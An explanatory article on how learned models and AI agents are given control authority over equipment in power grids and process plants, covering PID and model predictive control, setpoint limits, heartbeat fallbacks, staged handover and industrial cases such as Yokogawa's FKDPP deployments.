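# AI control of equipment in power grids and industrial systems

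## Control loops and degrees of authority

Power grids, refineries, chemical plants, pipelines and waterworks run on automatic control. Instruments measure pressures, levels and voltages, and machines respond by opening valves, starting pumps and tripping breakers. The computers and networks that do this are called operational technology (OT). Many owners now also use machine learning, which is software that derives its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by an engineer. Some models predict the next day's electricity demand or the failure of a pump. Others recommend a setting to the person on shift, and in some installations the model changes the setting itself. A model's control authority is its permission and technical ability to change the state of physical equipment.

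### A tank and its valve

In a closed loop, the controller uses the measured result of each move to choose the next, and no person approves the steps. For example, a controller might keep a tank two metres full while water flows in from an upstream process and out through a valve at the bottom. A sensor measures the level. The controller compares the reading with the setpoint (the target value, here 2.0 m) and sends a new position to the valve, which is the actuator (the device that acts on the process). If an upstream pump speeds up (a disturbance), the level rises, the controller opens the valve further, the sensor measures the result, and the cycle repeats.

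Some arithmetic shows what the controller has to do. Say the tank has a floor area of 10 square metres, with 20 cubic metres an hour flowing in and the same amount flowing out. Now the inflow jumps to 25. Left alone, the level climbs half a metre an hour. The simplest controller opens the valve in proportion to the error $e$, the measured level minus the setpoint. If it lets out an extra 25 cubic metres an hour for each metre of error, the level stops rising at 2.2 m, where the extra outflow matches the extra inflow. But it stays there, 20 cm too high, since without an error there would be no extra outflow. So engineers add a second term that keeps growing for as long as the error lasts, and sometimes a third that reacts to how fast the error is changing. The sum is proportional-integral-derivative control, or PID:

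$$u = u_0 + K_p\,e + K_i \int e\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

Here $u$ is the command to the valve, $u_0$ is the valve's resting position, and an engineer tunes the loop by adjusting the three constants $K$.

The 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists two alternatives to a closed loop. In an open loop, established settings determine the output, as when a timer opens the tank's valve at noon regardless of how full the tank is. In manual mode, people control the system completely.

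One loop can also supply the setpoint for another, and NIST gives cycle times ranging from milliseconds to minutes. Software with authority to change only the tank's setpoint can still empty the tank, even though it doesn't control the valve directly.

Recent research on AI agents still uses simple loops for basic control. *OperAItor* (2026) tests an agent framework for keeping a chemical process running through faults. Eight ordinary controllers regulate the process, using only the first two error terms and updating once a minute. One keeps the liquid level in a reactor steady by adjusting the outlet flow, as in the tank above. In tests under normal conditions, all eight settled after a setpoint change without triggering a protective interlock. This performance is the baseline for judging the agents' interventions.

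### The equipment

In a real plant, the tank's controller would probably be a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that runs local control logic. Where equipment is widely spread, as on a pipeline or in a water network, operators monitor and control it through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software. In one of NIST's examples, the control centre polls its field devices at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and can send them new setpoints.

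A distributed control system (DCS) controls a single site, such as a refinery or a power station, through a supervisory controller that sends setpoints to many local controllers. Grid operators monitor, analyse and control the transmission network with an energy management system (EMS). Engineers sort this equipment into layers, the Purdue levels, from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5.

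The safety instrumented system uses its own sensors, logic and actuators to bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. On the tank, it might be a high-level switch that closes the inlet no matter what the level controller is doing. NIST notes that designers historically kept these systems physically and logically separate from the control system, though some modern ones exchange data with it.

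### Automation before machine learning

Closed loops, such as the float valve in a toilet cistern, are older than computers. *PID Tuning via Desired Step Response Curve Fitting* (2025) dates the early development of PID control to between the 1870s and the 1920s and its modern form to the 1930s and 1940s, when controllers worked by compressed air or hydraulic fluid. Freely programmable digital controllers arrived in 1969, according to *The Future Internet of Things and Security of its Control Systems* (2016), but what controllers did stayed mostly the same, because plants tended to replace old devices one for one and engineers already knew how to tune PID loops.

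The 2025 paper on PID tuning cites a 1989 Japanese study that found PID in over 90% of control loops, and a 2002 US survey that found it in 97% of regulatory loops across petrochemicals, power and manufacturing. Both counts are old. *Industry Engagement with Control Research* (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2018 survey of the industry committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control. Of the 66 members who replied, 91% said PID had shown high impact in practice. Only 24% said the same of "intelligent control", a label that usually includes neural networks and fuzzy logic, although 59% expected it to have high impact in future. These are one committee's opinions from eight years ago, so they are some evidence of industry's starting point but little evidence of current practice.

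Model predictive control (MPC) sits between PID and machine learning. An MPC controller uses a model of the process to optimise a series of future moves, applies only the first, then takes new measurements and optimises again. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) describes it as standard in various industries since the 1980s, with one vendor alone reporting more than 1,000 implementations. MPC seldom replaces the simpler loops. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) notes that most industrial MPC works through lower-level PID controllers, so the optimiser chooses the setpoints and the PID controllers move the valves.

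Model predictive control (MPC) blurs the line between learned and non-learned control. Samad and colleagues point out that in most process plants, engineers build the model from plant data rather than from first principles. Refineries have therefore used models fitted to data to choose setpoints for decades. Newer methods differ in degree, since refinery applications generally assume a linear process, and an engineer can check a linear model far more easily than a neural network.

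The fastest automation leaves people out of the control loop. A protective relay on the grid, for example, measures current or voltage and trips a breaker when it detects a fault. According to NIST, most devices of this kind have local programming that lets them act without direct instructions from the control centre. They act locally because people may be unable to reliably provide the very fast, regular responses that some processes need.

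By a broad enough definition, AI already runs the grid. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies. It counts ladder logic (the rule diagrams that PLCs execute) and one class of safety instrumented systems as AI that does not use machine learning. It concentrates on machine learning, large language models and AI agents because these raise more complex safety and security problems. Treating learned models separately is sensible, since machines have moved valves and breakers unsupervised for generations and the open question is how much of this work learned models may do.

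### Degrees of authority

How much authority a model has depends on what happens between its output and the actuator. The first five rows below are ordered from least to most authority. Indirect control is a separate case because the model's authority depends on what other software does with its output.

| Degree | What happens | On the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The model predicts a quantity and recommends nothing | It predicts the inflow for the next six hours |
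| Advisory mode | The model recommends; a person decides and acts | It suggests a setpoint of 1.8 m, and the operator types it in or ignores it |
| Approved action | The model prepares a command, and the system sends it only after a person accepts it | The new setpoint appears on the screen with a button to accept it |
| Closed loop with human override | The model's commands go out without approval, and a person has time to step in | It changes the setpoint every few minutes, and the operator can switch it off before the tank overflows |
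| Closed loop without timely override | The model's commands go out without approval, and nobody could step in fast enough | It moves the valve, and the tank overflows before anybody can react |
| Indirect control | The model commands nothing, but an automatic program acts on its output | A scheduling program reads the inflow forecast and changes the setpoint |

ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes uses in the first two rows: machine learning models that improve forecasts, and decision-support tools that give operators real-time recommendations. CISA's guidance also works through an advisory case, in which a maintenance model with read-only access to plant data recommends when to take equipment out of service.

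Moving from advisory mode to approved action is a small change for the operator, who clicks a button instead of typing a number, but it requires a working path from the model's software to the controller. Once that path exists, removing the click may take only a change in the settings. An advisory system without such a path needs new connections before it can send commands without approval.

Whether a closed loop leaves time for an override depends on the plant as much as on the model. Suppose a model wrongly shuts the outlet valve while 20 cubic metres an hour keep flowing in. In the tank described earlier the level rises two metres an hour, and if the rim is at 3 m the operator has half an hour to notice. Put the same model on a narrow vessel with a floor area of half a square metre and the vessel overflows in ninety seconds. The software and the permission are identical in the two cases,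 and the degree of authority is not. (A safety instrumented system might close the inlet in time in both. That limits the damage, but it is one machine stopping another and gives the operator no more of a say.)

Indirect control is easy to overlook because the model has no authority of its own. If an engineer reads a forecast of electricity demand and then decides which power stations to start, the model only forecasts. But if dispatch software uses the forecast to set generator outputs without anybody approving them, an error in the forecast changes how much power the generators produce. An inventory of "AI with control access" would leave this model out. How much harm a bad forecast can do depends on the program that receives it, the limits in that program and how soon fresh measurements correct the mistake. A cruder forecast used in the same way would affect the same equipment, so the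 learned model may well be an improvement.

The electricity industry has its own classification. In a November 2024 white paper, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's bulk power system, named three modes of operation: active control, co-pilot and decision support. Decision support, judging by its name, corresponds roughly to the forecast and advisory degrees. NERC's "active control" includes systems that need a person's approval before they act, so a system in that mode could be either a closed loop or what the table calls approved action. Counting "active control" projects would therefore overstate how many systems act alone.

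CISA's vocabulary is similarly loose. Its guidance distinguishes passive AI systems from active ones, which directly influence control, and advises owners to limit active control "without a human in the loop". That qualification implies that an active system can also have a human in the loop.

### Ability, permission, use and the chance to intervene

Four different facts can lie behind the statement that an AI system controls a pump, and people often slide from one to another.

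One is technical ability, meaning whether the model's output can reach the controller as a command the controller will accept. CISA recommends designs that push data out of the OT network without giving the AI system lasting access back in. A model that receives its data over a strictly one-way link cannot write a setpoint through that link, however its owner or vendor describes the model. NIST also advises plants to leave the physical key switches on PLCs and safety systems in the "Run" position except during programming. This guards against changes to the logic, but ordinary setpoint changes will generally still go through.

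The owner decides what the model has permission to do, usually within limits. For example, the model may be allowed to move the tank's setpoint between 1.8 and 2.2 m, and only on the day shift. Ability can exist without permission, as with an intruder, and is often wider than permission even for an authorized model. An account that can write a setpoint of 2.1 m can also write 0, unless an engineer has programmed the controller to reject values outside the permitted range.

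Operators often switch off automatic control in routine use. *The Future Internet of Things and Security of its Control Systems* cites figures from 2015 for a typical plant, in which operators run 30% of the loops in manual mode. Another 15% have an output out of range, 30% make the process more variable, and only 25% improve the process. These are rough figures from a single source, and they concern plain PID loops, which operators have had since before the Second World War. A learned controller, too, may not run all day just because a plant has installed it and authorised its use. The share of operating hours in which the model's output actually reached the equipment would be a better measure of use than installation, authorisation or an "autonomous" label in a brochure.

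The last consideration is whether a person can realistically stop the system. A manual switch is necessary but far from sufficient, because the operator has to notice that something is wrong, work out that the model is the cause, and still have time to act. CISA urges caution with active systems because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. Where AI is changing control logic, CISA suggests using safety thresholds, alternative sensor readings or state changes to create points where a person can intervene. Someone must also be able to run the plant afterwards. NIST calls for systems that can step down from full automation to an emergency mode with more operator involvement, and then to fully manual operation, which requires staff who still know how to run the plant by hand.

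Under approved action, an operator must approve each command. People who supervise a reliable machine tend to stop checking it, a habit psychologists call automation bias, and an operator who accepts every prompt within a second is a weak safeguard. A plant run this way is, in practice, close to a closed loop.

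## Where learned models sit between sensors and actuators

Engineers usually describe a model's place in a plant by its level in the equipment hierarchy, which roughly indicates how fast the model must respond and how far it is from actuators such as valves. Two numbering schemes are in use. CISA and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, used a version of the Purdue levels in their December 2025 guidance that puts PLCs at level 1 and SCADA at level 2. ISA-95, a standard for connecting business systems to control systems, puts both one level higher, according to the OPC Foundation's *4.2.3 ISA-95*. A "level 2 model" could therefore run in a PLC or on a SCADA server, depending on the scheme.

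The table below follows the guidance's numbering and shortens its examples. The response times are approximate and combine figures from the OPC Foundation and *2.1 Automation pyramid*, a page by the software vendor UMH.

| Level | Equipment | Typical response time | What learned models do there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Milliseconds or less | Sensor data trains models and helps them find unusual readings |
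| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Up to about a second | Small pre-trained models detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | SCADA, DCS, operator screens | Seconds to minutes | Models detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, including historians (databases of past measurements) | Minutes to days | Models predict maintenance needs and give operators recommendations |
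| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Days to months | Language models and AI agents improve workflows; other models analyse plant and business data together |

CISA's table places predictive models mainly at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Most of the entries are forecasts, alerts or recommendations. Load balancing and maintaining a safe state, both at level 1, come closest to control, and no entry describes a model that chooses setpoints. But the table lists established and potential uses together and doesn't count installations, so it is poor evidence of how rare models that choose setpoints are.

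Response time explains much of the pattern. CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of OT. This matters more when the model takes part in control. Distance adds further delay. AWS's *Mapping to the ISA-95 Model* advises against making level 0 and 1 systems depend on remote computers and recommends keeping critical level 2 systems local too. This advice is more credible because it runs against Amazon's commercial interest in selling remote computing.

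However, a small model can be fast enough for the lowest levels. PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), from a committee of power engineers who work on protective relays, describes a neural network of nine neurons in a commercial relay. When one of a power line's three conductors has a fault, the relay opens that conductor at both ends and typically closes it again within a second, too soon for an operator to intervene. Sometimes the two healthy conductors keep feeding a small "secondary" arc at the fault, and closing onto it makes the line trip again. The network classifies the voltage waveform as arc or no arc. The relay combines this result with conventional tests based on harmonics and voltage angles, so a single mistake by the network doesn't necessarily determine the outcome.

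### Where the levels break down

Real equipment often departs from the hierarchy, in which data climbs one level at a time and commands come down the same way. For example, an edge controller, an industrial computer next to the machine, can run both the control logic of level 1 and the analysis of level 3. A battery-powered vibration sensor with a mobile connection can send its readings straight to a vendor's cloud, skipping the levels in between. CISA notes that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work.

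Some of this blurring predates the current interest in AI. The manual for the Fisher 8800C, a field instrument, describes a PID controller inside the device, which puts levels 0 and 1 in one housing.

So a model's level is a poor guide to its authority. The vibration sensor's cloud model may only email a maintenance planner. Another model in the same data centre may send setpoints back through a gateway to a PLC, in which case a computer nominally at level 4 is directing equipment at level 1. To tell them apart, an engineer has to follow each model's output to wherever it ends up. (The levels also serve as security boundaries, which is a separate reason to care about shortcuts.)

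### From a model's output to a valve

In a hypothetical plant, steam heats a reactor, and an ordinary PID controller adjusts the steam valve to hold the temperature at a setpoint of 147 °C. A learned model on a separate server can change that setpoint. The plant's engineers permit setpoints from 140 to 150 °C and changes of at most 0.5 °C a minute. The model then outputs a setpoint of 152 °C, which is above the permitted range.

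Before the model runs, software should check its inputs. Rockwell Automation's *Process Proportional + Integral + Derivative (PPID)* documents the PID function in one family of industrial controllers, where each measurement carries a quality code. The codes distinguish a live reading from a manually entered test value, a last known good value and a failed signal. If the plant exports the number without the code, the model receives a value that froze an hour ago in the same form as a fresh one.

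The model then computes its output from the checked data, a step called inference. Next come the limits. With $r$ as the model's output and $s_k$ as the setpoint after $k$ minutes, the combined rule is:

$$s_{k+1} = s_k + \operatorname{clip}\big(\operatorname{clip}(r, 140, 150) - s_k,\; -0.5,\; 0.5\big)$$

Here $\operatorname{clip}(x, a, b)$ is $x$ if $x$ lies between $a$ and $b$, and the nearer bound otherwise. The inner clip turns 152 into 150. The outer one lets the setpoint rise by only half a degree a minute, to 147.5, 148.0 and so on, so it reaches 150 after six minutes and stops. Without the range limit it would have reached 152 after ten minutes, because the rate limit only slows a bad instruction.

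Rockwell's function can limit both the value and the rate of change of a setpoint inside the controller. If the limits instead run in the same program as the model, one software fault can disable both the model and the limits.

The controller must also be in a mode that accepts outside setpoints. ABB's *Model predictive control technology demystified* describes the signals that pass between a DCS and a model predictive controller on an external server. A learned model on a separate server needs much the same connections. Besides measurements and outputs, the signals indicate which PID controllers will accept a setpoint and whether a controller's output is saturated (at the end of its range). The Fisher instrument likewise returns the limited setpoint to the supervising computer. Without that feedback, the model in the reactor example would keep calculating as though the plant were heading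 for 152 °C.

Rockwell's default settings show how much a model's authority depends on configuration. By default, an "external" source of commands is disabled and does not override an operator's lock. But the defaults also skip the limits on the valve command when the loop is in manual mode, and a program can supply the command in that mode. Unless an engineer has changed that default, a model that writes valve positions this way could bypass limits the engineer thought were in force.

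The PID controller then compares the measured temperature with the new setpoint and opens the steam valve further. The temperature lags behind the setpoint and may overshoot it, so a setpoint ceiling of 150 °C doesn't guarantee that the reactor stays below 150 °C. If the reactor gets too hot, the safety instrumented system should cut off the steam, provided it is separate from the control system, though NIST notes that some designs combine the two.

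### When the model stops responding

If the server running the model crashes, its last setpoint can stay in force. To detect a crash, engineers have the model's software regularly update a signal called a heartbeat, such as a counter that goes up by one each cycle. If the heartbeat does not change within a set time, the controller stops accepting the model's setpoints and switches to a fallback.

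Suppose the heartbeat stops four minutes into the ramp, when the setpoint is 149.0 °C, and the timeout is one minute. The controller keeps ramping towards 150 °C and reaches 149.5 °C before it detects the failure. The engineers have stored 147 °C as the last safe setpoint, which is the most recent one that kept the process steady and that an operator confirmed. Returning to it at half a degree a minute takes five minutes, so the plant is back at its original setpoint ten minutes after the ramp began.

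A long timeout leaves the plant following stale instructions, but a short one drops the model whenever the network is slow. The troubleshooting table in the Fisher manual, hosted by ManualsOnline, lists a timer set too low as one cause of unwanted switching. A heartbeat can also miss a failure if one part of the program keeps advancing the counter while the part that runs the model has frozen. It is better to advance the counter only after a new calculation on fresh data.

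When a controller loses its input from the model, its response depends on whether the model was sending a setpoint or a valve command. According to the Fisher manual, a controller that loses its remote setpoint switches to automatic and keeps regulating the temperature. If it was passing on a remote valve command, it switches to manual, where no feedback loop corrects the temperature. This is a good reason to have models adjust setpoints and let the PID controller operate the valve.

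Holding the last valve position can be dangerous. Control's *A complex DCS quandary* describes a start-up in which a fired heater's temperature reading went off the top of its scale. The controller switched to manual by default and held its last output, which supplied enough fuel to keep the temperature rising. Nobody noticed the change of mode during the busy start-up, and the heater was nearly destroyed. No learned model was involved. Rockwell's function lets engineers choose whether, when an interlock trips, the output holds its last good value or moves to a configured safe value, which for a heater would probably mean less fuel.

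Switching control between a model and an operator can also disturb the process. Suppose the operator takes over when the model's setpoint is 149 °C, but the operator's panel still shows an old setpoint of 145 °C. If the controller adopts 145 °C at once, and its proportional term moves the valve 5% for each degree of error, the valve jumps by 20%. Bumpless transfer prevents this by making the inactive source track the active one, so the operator starts at 149 °C and adjusts from there. Likewise, a model returning to service should start from the plant's current state, since its last output may be an hour old.

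### A permitted setpoint that is unsafe

None of these protections helps much if the reactor's temperature sensor is wrong by a plausible amount. For example, the sensor might have drifted so that it reads 4 °C low. Above 153 °C a side reaction slowly produces gas, and the safety system trips at 155 °C.

At the old setpoint of 147, the true temperature was 151, so the fault did no harm and nobody noticed it. At the new setpoint of 150, it is 154. The quality code reads "good", the setpoint is within its range, the ramp kept to its rate and the heartbeat is running. The safety system has its own accurate sensor, but 154 is below the trip point, so the reaction could go on for hours. If the safety system shared the faulty sensor, it would not trip until the true temperature reached 159.

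An operator could have made the same change by hand, and a PID controller would have followed the faulty sensor either way. But an optimiser moves the process towards its limits to increase profit, so it tends to use up the margin that was hiding faults like this one. Engineers can compare the sensor with a second one, or with the temperature expected from the steam flow. They can also set the model's ceiling lower, at 148 °C in this case, and accept a smaller improvement. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against alternative sensors, including their own senses.

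### Stages of handover

Owners generally give a model more authority in steps: offline testing, shadow running, advisory mode, closed-loop control within narrow limits, and then wider limits. CISA recommends moving from simple tests to realistic ones before any trial in production, but it sets no numerical pass marks, so owners largely decide how much evidence is enough.

The offline test uses recorded or simulated data. Engineers train the model on one part of the data and measure its errors on the rest. PSRC warns that if they adjust the model after seeing the test results, the test data has become training data and the error estimate will be too optimistic. Later tests can use hardware in the loop, with a real controller connected to a simulated process. Engineers should also test the model on equipment failures and extreme conditions. PSRC asks for at least two critical scenarios using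 real data, even for a model trained on simulations, because real faults often look different from simulated ones.

Real data on rare events is very hard to get. PSRC cites about 2,000 faults in a year on the high-voltage lines of China's State Grid, which total around 620,000 km, or one fault a year for every 310 km. If a model handles $n$ independent events without a mistake, one can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about $3/n$. Showing an error rate below 0.1% therefore requires the model to handle about 3,000 faults in a row without a mistake, about as many as that network has in a year and a half. Even a 99.9% success rate might not be good enough, because PSRC estimates that a protection scheme with that rate would cause dozens of failures a day if a major grid adopted it widely.

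In shadow running, the model receives live data and calculates outputs, but nothing acts on them. PSRC suggests running new protection software in this kind of monitoring mode for a period before it goes into operation. For the reactor, engineers would check how often the model's output falls outside the permitted range, how the model behaves when a sensor fails, and how far its output differs from what the operators did. Shadow running is good at catching absurd outputs and broken connections, but it gives much weaker evidence of benefit. If the model's output was 149 °C and the operator stayed at 147 °C, nobody learns what 149 °C would have done.

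In advisory mode, operators carry out some of the model's recommendations, which supplies some of the missing results. The owner can check how many they accepted, why they rejected the others, and whether the accepted ones improved yield or energy use. But operators will mostly accept advice they already agree with, which biases the sample and leaves the model's more unusual proposals untested.

A limited closed loop might let the model move the reactor's setpoint between 146 and 148 °C during the day shift. PSRC advises starting at non-critical points, expanding slowly and regularly comparing the results with a method that uses no AI. Alternating periods with the model on and off would give a fair comparison, provided the feedstock and weather are similar. The owner should also count how often operators take over, and deliberately stop the heartbeat signal to test the fallback.

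Widening the range to 140 to 150 °C exposes the model to conditions that may have been rare in its training data. Six months of good performance between 146 and 148 °C is weak evidence of how it will behave at 141 °C. Each extension is a new test, and the earlier record mostly supports relying on the parts that have not changed, such as the network connection and the fallback.

### Drift and retraining

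Learned models also lose accuracy as the plant gradually becomes less like their training data. Pipes foul, catalysts lose activity, suppliers change the feedstock and technicians replace sensors. CISA calls this loss of accuracy model drift and lists it among the risks to safety and availability.

Older optimisers had the same problem. *Best practices improve control system performance*, an Oil & Gas Journal trade article from before the current wave of machine learning, reported that model predictive controllers and real-time optimisers commonly lost half their original value within three years. About 25% failed within months of commissioning, and another 40% failed within about three years for lack of support and monitoring. These are rough industry figures, but they suggest that upkeep matters as much as the initial test.

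CISA recommends logging the model's inputs and outputs, watching for unusual results and defining thresholds at which the plant goes back to non-AI control. For the reactor, useful warnings would include a rising share of outputs that hit the 150 °C limit and a growing gap between predicted and measured temperatures.

The obvious remedy is retraining, which replaces the model that passed the tests with one that may be better on average but worse in some situation the old one handled well. In a closed loop, the recent data can cause this. If the old model kept the reactor close to 149 °C for a year, the new data contains almost no readings near 142 °C, and a model trained mainly on that year may perform badly at that temperature. PSRC also points out that retraining after a change in the grid could take a relay out of service and leave part of the network unprotected.

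CISA advises owners to keep refining models with new data and to validate them in simulation before deployment. That is probably not enough after a substantial retraining of a model with control authority. A cautious owner would freeze the version in service, run its replacement in shadow mode, give the replacement control within narrow limits at first, and keep the old version ready to restore. An owner cannot do this with a model that keeps learning while it controls the plant, because the version in operation always differs slightly from the one that was tested.

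## Process plants and industrial cooling

Refineries and large chemical plants often already have software that chooses setpoints in a closed loop, usually model predictive control (MPC). A learned controller is worth using there only if it performs better than MPC, costs less to set up, or can run equipment that MPC can't.

### How model predictive control works

One of Google's server floors makes a good worked example. Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, used MPC to run dozens of air-handling units, which blow cooled air past the servers. Every 30 seconds the controller chose a fan speed and a water-valve opening for each unit by minimising a cost over the next $L$ steps:

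$$\min_u \sum_{\tau=t}^{t+L} \sum_i \Big[ \sum_s q_s \big(x_i^s[\tau] - x_{sp}^s\big)^2 + \sum_c r_c \big(u_i^c[\tau] - u_{\min}^c\big)^2 \Big]$$

Here $x_i^s[\tau]$ is the predicted value of a quantity $s$ near unit $i$, such as the air temperature in front of the servers, and $x_{sp}^s$ is its setpoint. The command $u_i^c$ is a fan speed or a valve opening. The weights $q_s$ and $r_c$ determine how much a degree of error matters compared with extra power and water. The commands also have to satisfy constraints on their range and on how far they move in one step:

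$$u_{\min}^c \le u_i^c[\tau] \le u_{\max}^c, \qquad \big|u_i^c[\tau] - u_i^c[\tau-1]\big| \le \Delta^c$$

A linear model predicts each reading from the last five readings and commands nearby, plus disturbances such as server heat. The optimiser assumes these disturbances will stay constant.

A simple example has one fan at its minimum speed, an aisle 1 °C too warm, and a controller that looks only one step ahead. If each extra percentage point of fan speed cools the aisle by 0.05 °C, and the weights are 1 for temperature and 0.0025 for fan speed, the controller adds the number of points $v$ that minimizes $(1 - 0.05v)^2 + 0.0025v^2$. The minimum is at $v = 10$, which leaves the aisle 0.5 °C too warm because further cooling doesn't justify the extra power. With a tenth of the weight on fan speed, the increase is about 18 points. If the fan may move only 4 points per step, the controller raises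 it by 4 and recalculates at the next step.

On the server floor, the full plan contained about 1,200 numbers. Every 30 seconds, the controller moved the planning window forward by one step and replaced the plan. This receding horizon limits the damage from a poor prediction, as long as the error shows up in the next measurement in time to correct it.

The number of plants that use model predictive control (MPC) is hard to determine. The IEEE Control Systems Society's figure comes from one vendor, so it is only a lower bound, and counts of installations may include systems that are no longer switched on.

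MPC has known weaknesses too. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, says that advanced process control (APC), the industry's name for MPC and related methods, copes badly with rapid vaporisation, large changes in raw materials and changes in machinery. In *Smart control, real impact*, Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025) say a typical APC project takes seven to eight months and includes extensive tests in which engineers make a step change to an input and record the response. They all work for Yokogawa or its subsidiary KBC, and Yokogawa sells a learned alternative to APC.

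### What changes when the controller is learned

The smallest change is to learn the process model and leave the optimiser alone, as Lazic and colleagues did on the server floor. They started with a model that predicted no change. For three hours they varied every fan speed and valve opening at random, in small steps within a safe range, and fitted the model to the responses. They fitted a second model to a week of records from the old PID controllers, 56 times as much data, and ran the floor with each model for about a day. In periods when temperature and pressure were close to target, the cost of power and water averaged 110.2 with the three-hour model and 117.9 with the one-week model. The old controllers had kept conditions so steady that their records contained little information about what happens when a fan speeds up.

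Neural networks can make the predictions instead. The software generates many candidate commands, predicts the result of each, and sends the one with the best predicted result. Engineers can still exclude forbidden commands before the software chooses.

A learned policy removes the need to search for the best controls while the process runs. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) defines the goal of reinforcement learning as finding the best mapping from the state of the process to its controls. The optimisation happens during training, so the running controller only has to evaluate the mapping. This is fast, but it makes limits harder to change. An engineer can lower a temperature ceiling in MPC by editing one number, but if a policy was trained with the old ceiling in its rewards, the engineer has to retrain it or add a separate step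 that clips its output.

The label "reinforcement learning" covers all three designs. Lazic and colleagues use it for their model predictive control (MPC) system. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) is stricter and does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source that rules out predictive control. This distinction matters less to a system's control authority than whether its output reaches the equipment without approval.

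### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP) algorithm in 2018. They tried it in 2019 on a training rig with three water tanks, then in 2020 on a simulation of an entire chemical plant. The first working plant to use it was a butadiene unit in Yokkaichi, Japan, which belonged to JSR and now belongs to ENEOS Materials.

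A distillation column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. The liquid level in the column has to stay steady to maintain quality, and the column should use as much waste heat as possible to save money on steam. A rain shower can upset this balance by suddenly cooling the column. According to Yokogawa's customer account *"A world's first" is now routine*, neither the plant's distributed control system (DCS) nor its advanced process control (APC) had managed to maintain the balance, so operators adjusted two valves by hand.

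FKDPP sets the positions of those two valves itself. No PID controller could do this, so an operator has to take over if the AI stops.

The team built a simulator from the plant's design data and trained the policy in it. They compared the policy's behaviour with past operating records, including periods when problems occurred, and then with live data. In the advisory stage that followed, operators typed the suggested valve positions into the DCS. Finally, the team connected the policy's output directly to the DCS, kept the existing interlocks and emergency shutdown systems, and prepared a plan for AI malfunctions. The policy ran the column for 35 consecutive days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, while operators only monitored it.

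Operators could stop the AI at any time, but a manager recalled several of them phoning during the 35 days to ask whether they were allowed to. The AI was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Their doubt about whether they had permission could have delayed them in an emergency. Staff say operators are now comfortable with the AI, though operators still need practice at moving the valves by hand because they have to take over if it stops.

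The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and Yokogawa (2023) announced the system's formal adoption after almost a year of operation. The companies reported stable levels across outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C, no off-specification product, and 40% less steam than under manual control. According to the undated customer account, the system is still in routine use and holds the level within 5% of the target. The plant's operators hope to reach 2%.

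There is some doubt about the claim that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during the shutdown. The 2023 announcement lists this as a benefit, and Donepudi and colleagues add that the model needed no retraining. But according to the customer account, a new version with higher stability started up in April 2022, after that shutdown. The old version might still have worked, and perhaps the new one was simply better. Even so, a year of operation with a revised model is weaker evidence of robustness than a year with an unchanged one.

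### Fadhili and the newer plant cases

In October 2025 Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several FKDPP agents jointly control the acid gas removal unit, which washes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas with a chemical called an amine, then cleans the amine with steam for reuse. Each agent is a trained control policy, not a language model. Engineers trained the agents in a simulator and introduced them in three phases until the agents controlled the core of the process. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* reports that the rollout proceeded by subsection and left the plant's safety interlocks intact.

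Aramco and Yokogawa reported that their AI control agents at Fadhili initially cut amine and steam use by 10–15% and power use by around 5%, though they were still evaluating the system. They also reported a significant decrease in manual intervention, which suggests that operators still step in sometimes. *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents at Fadhili* (Gas Processing News, 2025) reproduces the companies' announcement, which doesn't give the number of valves or setpoints the agents adjust, how long they had run, or the baseline for the percentages. Other trade outlets repeat the same figures, so their coverage adds hardly any evidence.

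A missing figure for the quality of the treated gas matters because some of the saving could come from using up a safety margin. Imubit's *Acid gas removal optimization for LNG and gas processing* explains that plants circulate extra amine to keep the gas within specification. Reducing that margin is fine until the incoming gas gets worse. Imubit sells neural-network optimisers to refineries and gas plants, and its article describes a learned model that aims to minimise steam-boiler duty. The article explains the approach, but refineries considering it would need measured results from a named unit, including which setpoints the network writes, for how many hours, and compared with what.

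A second Aramco case comes from one of the company's own engineers. Patel (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Optimization In Process Industry*, reports the implementation of a reinforcement learning method on a unit that separates natural gas liquids. The agent learned how energy use rises with production and how the best compromise shifts when prices change. In the one-page conference abstract, Patel gives no savings figures and doesn't say whether the agent's output went to the equipment or to a person, so the case can't be counted as closed-loop control.

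*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists two further real-world deployments. One is a gas-turbine controller that Dubai's electricity and water utility developed with Siemens Energy. The other controls cooling at network sites of the Canadian telecoms company TELUS, using agents that engineers trained in a digital replica.

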